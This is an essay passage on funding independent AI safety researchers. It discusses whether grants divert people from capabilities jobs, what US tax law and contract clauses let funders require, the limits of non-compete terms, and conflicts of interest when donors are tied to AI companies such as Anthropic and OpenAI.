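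In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund manager who worked at ARC Evals argued that the fund's shortage of money was probably leading more researchers to join Anthropic. There were few jobs in safety, and the manager knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted work close to safety and some job security. The manager had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December. The manager strongly suspected that many of the people the fund couldn't afford to support would be less likely to join such a company if they had a grant.

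The manager's claim is plausible, but the manager was helping to raise money for the fund, and the evidence came from conversations, partly with people who hoped for grants. Another participant agreed that the claim held while money was short. With more money, the fund would also pay talented beginners to train, and this participant expected those grants to do more to advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Although grants can keep people with job offers out of AI companies, they can also make other people skilled enough to be hired there.

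The fund's records could provide a test. When money ran short in 2023, the fund raised its bar and turned away people whose scores would have won them a grant a few months earlier. A researcher could compare them with earlier grantees who had similar scores, checking how many in each group worked on safety teams and how many on capabilities teams two years later. The comparison would be imperfect because AI companies' hiring rate had also changed. A lottery among acceptable applicants would avoid that problem.

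Either test needs a lot of people. If 10% of refused applicants and 5% of funded ones went into capabilities work, a study would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Long-Term Future Fund would have needed several years to make that many grants, but BlueDot has made enough in 2026 alone.

### What a grant agreement can bind

A funder who doesn't want to rely on goodwill can put conditions in a contract. Contracts are best at controlling how money is spent. The funder can restrict what the grantee spends the grant on, require reports and receipts, and oblige the grantee to return anything unspent or misspent. A funder will rarely sue a researcher who has already spent $50,000 on rent, so the threat of withholding the next payment is usually more useful.

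US tax law requires some of these conditions. Under section 4945, a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, owes a 20% tax on a grant to an individual for study or research unless the Internal Revenue Service has approved its selection procedure in advance. The procedure must be objective and non-discriminatory, and the people who choose grantees must not be in a position to benefit privately from the choice. The foundation must also get a report at least once a year. If it learns that a grantee has misused the money, it has to investigate, withhold further payments and take reasonable steps to recover the money.

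Public charities, which raise money more widely, don't need this approval, but they must keep records and make sure each grant serves a charitable purpose. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend gifts, can't pay individuals without incurring a tax. This is one reason so much of the money for independent researchers passes through a charity such as Manifund.

The grant agreement needs a clause on who owns the work. An American employer usually owns what its staff write at work, but a grantee is not an employee, so Ines would own her code and her write-up unless she signed them over. The funder could ask her for a licence to use them, or for a promise not to sell them exclusively to an AI company.

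The law protects property that already belongs to a charity. Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its tests. If the founders of an American charity take its software or data into their own company for less than it is worth, they generally have to repay the difference, plus a tax of 25%, although they can take their expertise for free.

Confidentiality clauses are also legal, and Ines could promise to show a named adviser any worrying result and wait 30 days before publishing it. The clause would do little to stop someone determined to publish, because a charity suing for damages would struggle to show it had lost money. The clause should also leave grantees free to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

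Funders have the least power over what grantees do after the grant ends. California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, voids almost any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful profession or business. Since 2024 this has also applied to contracts signed in other states. English courts may enforce a restriction, but only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. That interest is usually something like trade secrets or customer lists, and a charity's wish to slow AI development would be an unusual one. A clause requiring grantees to repay the money if they join an AI company might fail for the same reasons.

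So even a well-written agreement would probably not have prevented the founding of Mechanize. Open Philanthropy could have restricted what Epoch did with its data or stopped funding Epoch, but it couldn't have stopped three former employees from starting a company.

### Whether researchers can trust the funders

Researchers also have reason to check on funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. He later joined Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, took part. Some of their grantees criticise Anthropic. Both men had long funded safety research, and may have invested because they thought Anthropic would be more careful than its rivals.

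Donations from AI companies' staff could soon be much larger. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If founders and staff gave safety groups 0.1% of that valuation each year, they would give $380 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

A forum essay published soon afterwards argued that this could weaken the organisations meant to oversee Anthropic, even if every donor was sincere. Employees who share colleagues, information and a financial interest in the company will tend to favour research that fits its plans. Groups that want to force it to slow down will get less money, even if nobody orders it. The essay compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even when the drugs are good.

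The essay also predicts that within five years Anthropic money will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. Its author will accept having been wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups it supports produce findings that lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The growth comparison needs some care because American charities are allowed to do only limited lobbying, so groups that campaign for new laws would have trouble raising charitable money from anyone.

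The outcome may be milder, because Anthropic's employees disagree with each other and some may pay for work that criticises their employer. Governments and older foundations also fund the field. But an independent researcher who lives on one grant at a time is less able than a large nonprofit to replace a donor they have annoyed.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch built, but Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the work and would have access to most of it. Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

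Before sharing anything sensitive, an applicant can ask where the money comes from, who will read the proposal, and whether any of those readers work for an AI company or own shares in one. The grant agreement can bind the funder too. If Ines's grant came from a regrantor at an AI company, she could ask for a clause barring the regrantor from passing on her unpublished results, and ask that someone without ties to the company handle her reports.
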